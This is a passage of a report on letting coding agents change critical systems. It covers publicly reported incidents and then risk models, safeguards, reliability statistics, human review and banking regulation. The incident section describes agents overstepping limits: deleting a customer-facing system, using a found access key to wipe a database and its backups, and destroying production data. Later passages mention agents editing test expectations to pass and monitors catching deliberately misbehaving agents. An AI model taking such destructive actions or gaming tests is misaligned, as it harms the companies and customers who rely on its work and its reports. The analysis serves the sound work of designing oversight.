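These accounts come from people who led or worked on the projects, usually for other engineers. Nobody did the same migration without agents for comparison. Companies are also more likely to present projects they completed, so the accounts are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they succeed.

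### Amazon's disputed outage

The accidents that reached the news mostly involved agents that ran commands on live systems, rather than agents that wrote subtly wrong code.

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division had an outage involving Kiro, its coding agent. The Financial Times reported on it on February 20, 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make changes without oversight, and it chose to delete and recreate a customer-facing system, causing a 13-hour outage. The agent had the permissions of a human operator, and no second person had to approve the change. A senior employee quoted by The Stack called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

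Amazon disputes this version and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions a person or program acts under). It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about the problem. It adds that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same fault. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

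The two versions agree about much of what happened. The accident could have both causes, since an agent can choose a destructive action and a misconfigured role can allow it. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same system, but an engineer who knew customers were using it would be less likely to consider deletion a reasonable repair. Neither version attributes the outage to Kiro misreading code, and Amazon's later requirement for a second person's approval addresses weak review.

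The Financial Times reported a second incident, involving the assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud division "entirely false", and said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing cloud service. These statements could both be true if the incident happened outside that division, but there is too little public information to assess this.

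### Three deletions in 2026

In April 2026, a Cursor agent running a Claude Opus model deleted the production database of a startup called PocketOS. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent found an access key in the codebase during a routine task, used it to reach and delete the database, and then deleted the backups. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) also says the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in.

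Someone who worked at PocketOS would presumably have known what the key could reach, and that knowledge might have prevented the deletion. But the agent could use the key without understanding the company's code. The main fault was that one key, stored where any reader of the code could find it, gave access to the live data and its backups. An honest work report can help a developer reject a bad code change while it is still a proposal, but the agent's apology had limited value because it came after the data was deleted.

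Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production environment for a test environment and destroyed the database. The agent reported the loss and said it was at fault, and backups restored only part of the data. Unfamiliarity probably contributed more in this case, because which database is live may be recorded only in a settings file or known only to someone on the team. Antipov nevertheless treats the accident as a lesson about the danger of unrestricted permissions. If the agent had had access only to the test database, it could have made the same mistake without affecting the live data.

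Another deletion may have had a technical cause. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* points to junctions, a Windows feature that links one folder to another. A clean-up command that follows such a link can delete files outside the folder the user meant to clean. This is the clearest case of an agent mishandling the technology itself. But junctions are a documented part of a very common operating system, so the accident is weak evidence of how agents handle a company's private code.

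In all four cases, narrower permissions or a required approval could have prevented or limited the damage, regardless of what the agent understood. At PocketOS and in the July case, the agents may have chosen the wrong action because they lacked local knowledge. None of the four accidents is known to have started with an agent misreading unfamiliar source code, the kind of failure most of the benchmarks and experiments measure.

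### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports record failures but not how often agents did similar work safely. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. If agents had done a million comparable tasks, that would be about one accident in 5,000, and if they had done a billion, about one in five million. Nobody has published the number of tasks, so the list can't show whether agents are dangerous or unusually safe. Cyera sells security software, including a product for controlling agents, so it has an interest in making the problem look large.

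Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but readers can't check this without knowing how many changes were made with and without AI. Its cloud division had a more serious 15-hour outage in October 2025, which Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software. That outage attracted attention because it disrupted services such as Snapchat and Fortnite, not because an agent was involved. A small outage at a single company may reach the news only if it involved AI.

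As agents write more of a company's code, the label "AI-related" will also become less informative. At the company with the doubling target, about 90% of pull requests carried an AI label by April 2026. Even if those changes were as reliable as human ones, about 90% of the faults would come from AI-labelled code. A useful comparison would use the number of faults per change for each kind of code and allow for differences in difficulty.

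News reports can also get basic facts wrong. Mallett's article on PocketOS describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, which makes the Claude model but not the editor. Such errors matter when someone uses a collection of reports to decide whether a model, a harness or a company's own settings caused most of the damage.

The largest gap is silent failures, which are missing from incident reports because nobody has noticed them. A deleted database stops an application immediately, but a billing system that rounds invoices wrongly keeps running. The mistake could be reported only after an auditor, a customer or a later developer noticed it, and by then nobody may know that an agent made the change.

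The small number of public accidents caused by misread code is not strong evidence that such misreadings are rare, because wrong calculations can go unnoticed. A company with ten deletions and no wrong calculations would have the same incident record as one with ten deletions and a thousand undiscovered wrong calculations. A company could tell which situation it was in only by looking for errors in changes that appeared to succeed, for example by having people who know the business check a random sample of merged changes in detail.

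## Letting agents change critical systems

How much an agent may do on its own should depend on how much harm an unnoticed error could do, how likely the company's checks are to catch it, and how easily the company could undo the damage. Public benchmark scores are little help in judging any of these. By this standard, an agent can sometimes have more freedom with a bank's nightly ledger job than with a small payments rule, because the bank can compare every balance the job produces with the old program's result. Most financial companies in the European Union must already test software changes and keep approval independent of the people who make them, but most official advice specific to AI agents is voluntary.

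### Three changes by the same agent

Suppose a bank gives one agent three jobs. The first is to add a chart to an internal dashboard of open support tickets. The second is to add a rule that holds payments of more than $10,000 to a new recipient until an employee approves them. The third is to speed up the program that posts interest to two million accounts every night, without changing its results.

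As in the formula for silent failures, $w$ is the share of changes that the agent gets wrong and $d$ the share of those that checks reveal before release. An error that gets through does harm worth $h$ a day for the $T$ days until someone notices. It then costs $r$ to put right, including losses that the bank can't recover. The expected cost of unnoticed errors per change is

$$E = w(1-d)(hT + r).$$

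In every row of the table, the agent gets 20% of changes wrong. All the figures are invented, but their relative sizes are plausible.

| Change | Errors revealed before release | Daily harm | Days unnoticed | Cost to put right | Expected cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard chart | 50% | $50 | 5 | $100 | $35 |
| Payments rule | 70% | $20,000 | 10 | $50,000 | $15,000 |
| Ledger job, ordinary tests | 70% | $10,000 | 30 | $200,000 | $30,000 |
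| Ledger job, outputs compared | 99.9% | $10,000 | 30 | $200,000 | $100 |

A better agent lowers the cost in every row by the same proportion. If it got 5% of changes wrong instead of 20%, the payments rule would cost $3,750. Comparing the old and new outputs cuts the cost of the ledger job by a factor of 300 with the same agent. A benchmark score only helps estimate $w$, and it is a poor guide even to that because scores fall on private code.

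The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber-security agencies from five countries, recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For code changes, a company also has to ask whether it would notice an error. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it. For example, a payment to a criminal's account is just as hard to recover if a manager approved it.

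The agent could release the dashboard chart on its own once the automated tests pass, using an account that can only read ticket data. If managers later use the chart to set bonuses, errors will do more harm, and the bank should reconsider whether the agent may release it alone.

The payments rule needs much more human involvement, although it may take only ten lines of code. Suppose the bank intends the $10,000 limit to apply to a recipient's total for the day, but nobody wrote that down. The agent checks each payment separately, and the tests all pass because each uses only one payment. A fraudster can now send four payments of $9,000. Someone responsible for payments policy could prevent this by writing examples before the agent starts, such as one where a customer sends three payments of $4,000 to the same new recipient in one day and the third must wait. The example becomes a test, so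 it can also catch later changes that break the rule.

For the ledger job, the agent can keep trying in an isolated environment until the balances match. A named person should still decide when the new program takes over. If the bank also wanted a new way of calculating interest, the old balances would no longer show whether the new program was correct, and the change would need the same treatment as the payments rule.

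### Safeguards before and after release

A company can start by testing agents on its own finished work, as Meta does with REAP. It can report the results separately for each kind of change, since good results on dashboards don't show that an agent can be trusted with the ledger.

Before the agent edits the ledger job, the bank should run the old program on saved inputs and store the results as tests. The inputs should include awkward cases such as closed accounts, a leap day and balances on the boundary between two interest rates. Because the expected values come from running the program, they don't depend on whether the agent understands the code. The evidence for this approach is indirect but fairly strong, since records of the old behaviour exposed the errors in the COBOL translations and the shopping mall migration. A person should control any change to the expected values, because an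 agent that can edit them could make a failing test pass without fixing the code.

Narrow permissions protect against a different danger, the destructive commands behind the publicly reported accidents. An agent rewriting the ledger job needs the source code and test data, but not the password to the live database. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds a theoretical reason to limit permissions. It models a fleet of coding agents that all run on the same AI model. A bad update to that AI model affects every agent at once, so spreading work across more agents doesn't average out the risk. Giving the update to a few agents first reduces the number exposed, but preventing the harm requires removing the destructive permission or limiting which agents hold it. The paper's parameters are illustrative, so its analysis supports the reasoning but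 doesn't estimate how much harm a company would avoid.

A staged release applies a change to a small share of users first. This limits the damage from the payments rule but may not reveal an error. Suppose the bank handles 100,000 payments a day and applies the new rule to 1% of them. If the rule goes wrong on one payment in 10,000, the trial will produce one error every ten days on average. The chance of any error in the first three days is only 26%, and someone would still have to recognise it.

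In parallel running, both programs process the same live data but only the old one's results count. That would reveal the COBOL rounding error on the first night. An error in a year-end calculation could stay hidden for months, so the bank should also replay saved data from past year-ends. For the payments rule, a parallel run would list the payments that the rule would have held. A specialist could spot the ones held by mistake, but the list would not include the fraudster's four payments.

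Rollback also works differently for code and data. The bank can restore the old ledger program in minutes, but that doesn't correct the balances the new one has already posted. Statements and tax reports may have used those balances too, so the repair gets harder every night the new program runs. The bank should keep the earlier balances and rehearse the full correction before the switch, because an untested rollback may not work.

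### What 300 clean tasks can show

A company might hope to skip some of these safeguards by showing that its agent is reliable. That takes more evidence than most companies can collect. If the agent's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tasks is $(1-p)^n$. To support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the company needs

$$0.99^n \leq 0.05,$$

which requires 299 tasks without a single failure. A rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same calculation to tests for harmful model outputs. Ten clean tasks, which might feel like a good trial period, are compatible with a failure rate as high as 25.9%, according to *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026).

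The company would have had to plan for 473 tasks to tolerate one failure, or 628 to tolerate two. *CORE-RL* (2026) shows the same pattern with a looser target, a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence, which takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. The company also can't keep adding tasks until the result looks good, because each extra check is another chance to pass by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method that avoids this problem and lets testing stop at any time, by continually updating an upper limit on the chance of meeting a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the test inputs are independent and come from the same distribution, which is hard to guarantee when a company's work changes from month to month.

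This arithmetic assumes that the company sees every failure. If its checks reveal only half of them, 299 apparently clean tasks support a true rate below about 2%, and the company needs 598 to support a rate below 1%. If the checks can't reveal a certain kind of error, no number of clean tasks can show how often it occurs. A local evaluation is therefore weakest on silent failures, which matter most for the payments rule.

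Records from everyday work can also hide an agent's failures. If a reviewer rejected the bad changes and the company counts only the accepted ones, the clean record shows that the reviewer was good. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that the operator needs to know the failure rate without the reviewer. Even at a failure rate of 0.5% per action, 1,000 unattended actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

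Even if an agent passed all 132 of Meta's tasks, that would support only the claim that its failure rate is below about 2.2%. But a small evaluation can still rule an agent out. For example, five failures in 30 tasks are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is above 6%.

A company can also use a pilot to decide which changes to release without review. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method in which experts check a set number of pilot answers. The method then selects the rule that releases the most answers while keeping the error rate among those released below a limit. A bank might use it to compare several pass marks from an AI reviewer. The error rate among released changes is the one a company cares about, but the method depends on experts who can recognise the errors.

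### Granting and withdrawing autonomy

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority for one type of action at a time. Hundreds of successful service restarts are no evidence that the agent can safely replace passwords across a system. One practitioner has proposed giving an agent more freedom once people approve about 95% of its proposals without changes, but Jarmak found no measurement to support that number. The approval rate alone can mislead. If a reviewer approves every database query after correcting which customer it applies to, the approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would repeat a serious mistake without review.

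A new model, prompt or harness can invalidate an agent's track record. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. Each level requires different evidence. An agent earns a level for one class of tasks and loses it automatically if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. The highest level also requires a signed record of where each change came from and a log that others can replay. This is a proposal, but automatic demotion makes sense for companies whose agents change model every few months.

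For some actions, the possible harm is so large and failures are so rare that no company could collect enough evidence that an agent can do them safely. Jarmak argues that these actions should always need human authorisation, however many routine tasks the agent has completed successfully. Current practice is more cautious. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) lists human authority over merging as documented practice, and lists automated merging as experimental even for changes of limited risk.

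### The dispute over mandatory human review

The best argument for mandatory review is that a person may know something the agent could not have found out. A payments specialist would know about the daily limit and, if the bank had never settled what it wanted, would have the authority to decide. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that a human approve any high-impact action before an agent takes it, and that people, not the agent, decide which actions need approval.

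The objection to human review is that reviewers have limited attention. A team with ten hours a week for review and 200 changes to approve has three minutes for each. At the company that tried to double its output, reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting. Jarmak cites Green, who compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people work with such systems and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. Those policies didn't concern code review, but the problem is similar. Some financial regulators have doubts too. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board think keeping overall accountability is more important.

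An approval step can also fail for technical reasons. Jarmak built a queue to hold decisions for human review and later found scripts that bypassed it when a required component was missing. A company can test for this by rejecting a change and checking that nobody can release it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) would count a system as human-approved only if the log shows that approvals are substantive. A company could check its log for rejections, questions and corrections, or add known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

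Reviewers may catch more harmful changes if they review fewer changes overall. If only 20 of the 200 weekly changes could do serious harm, the same team could spend half an hour on each of those. In an experiment by Kale and colleagues, which Jarmak summarises, sending people only the cases an automated monitor had flagged raised detection by about 15% compared with blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The agents in that experiment were deliberately misbehaving, so the gain in ordinary code review could be quite different.

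How a company asks for approval also matters. In another experiment, with 199 participants, steps that forced people to think for themselves made them rely less on wrong AI advice, while explanations didn't. Participants liked the most effective steps least. For the payments rule, a company could ask the approver to predict what should happen to three payments of $4,000 before seeing what the agent's code does with them.

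Mandatory review is therefore easy to justify for the payments rule, especially if the reviewer starts with the requirement instead of the code. For the ledger job, comparing two million balances will find more errors than reading the program, and a person's time is better spent explaining the differences. For the dashboard, review may not be worth it. Half an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour costs $50, more than the $35 a perfect review would save.

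### Binding rules

Some of these safeguards are already law for banks in the European Union. The technical rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers financial companies, apply to "all changes to software". That includes changes that a coding agent wrote, though the provisions on software changes don't mention agents.

Companies must test and approve systems before use and after maintenance, with more testing for more critical systems. They must review source code using both static and dynamic tests, and have procedures for aborting a change or recovering from a failed one. They must also keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them. An agent that approved its own work would seem to conflict with that requirement. It is less clear whether a second agent could be the independent approver, because the rule refers to functions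 and doesn't explicitly require a person, though a cautious bank would appoint a person. The rules also let companies make emergency changes and assess and approve them afterwards, provided there are adequate safeguards.

Access rules require companies to grant only the access a task needs and to be able to identify at all times who did what in their systems. This is difficult when an agent works through an engineer's account, so the agent should have its own account. Customer data in test environments must normally be anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised. A bank that wants to replay last year's transactions there therefore has to disguise them first or get approval for a specific, time-limited exception.

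Safety standards can have a similar practical effect in other industries. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires more verification, and more of it done independently, the worse a failure could be. If a tool replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output, developers must qualify the tool. Qualifying a language model whose answers vary from run to run would probably be very hard. The standard isn't a law, but aviation regulators accept it as a way to show that software meets their requirements.

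### Voluntary guidance

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces revised guidance from three US bank regulators on the statistical and financial models that banks use. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and banks face no supervisory criticism for departing from it. It also excludes ordinary rule-based software, so it would not cover the payments rule whether a person or an agent wrote the code. The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to manage these risks in the meantime. That seems right, because a customer's loss doesn't depend on which document covers the software.

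The guidance from the five countries' cyber-security agencies is the most restrictive, though it is not binding. It advises organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and to expand an agent's access and autonomy in phases. A strict reading would rule out using agents for either the payments rule or the ledger job. A more practical reading is that drafting code in an isolated environment can be low-risk even if running it on live accounts is not. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to start with lower-risk uses, while encouraging organisations to keep adopting AI.

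More guidance followed in October. In Britain, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice at financial firms. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, outlined a framework for AI governance, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Three US agencies listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for and recovering from incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Banks may face closer supervision before new rules. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people familiar with regulators' growing efforts to contain AI risks.
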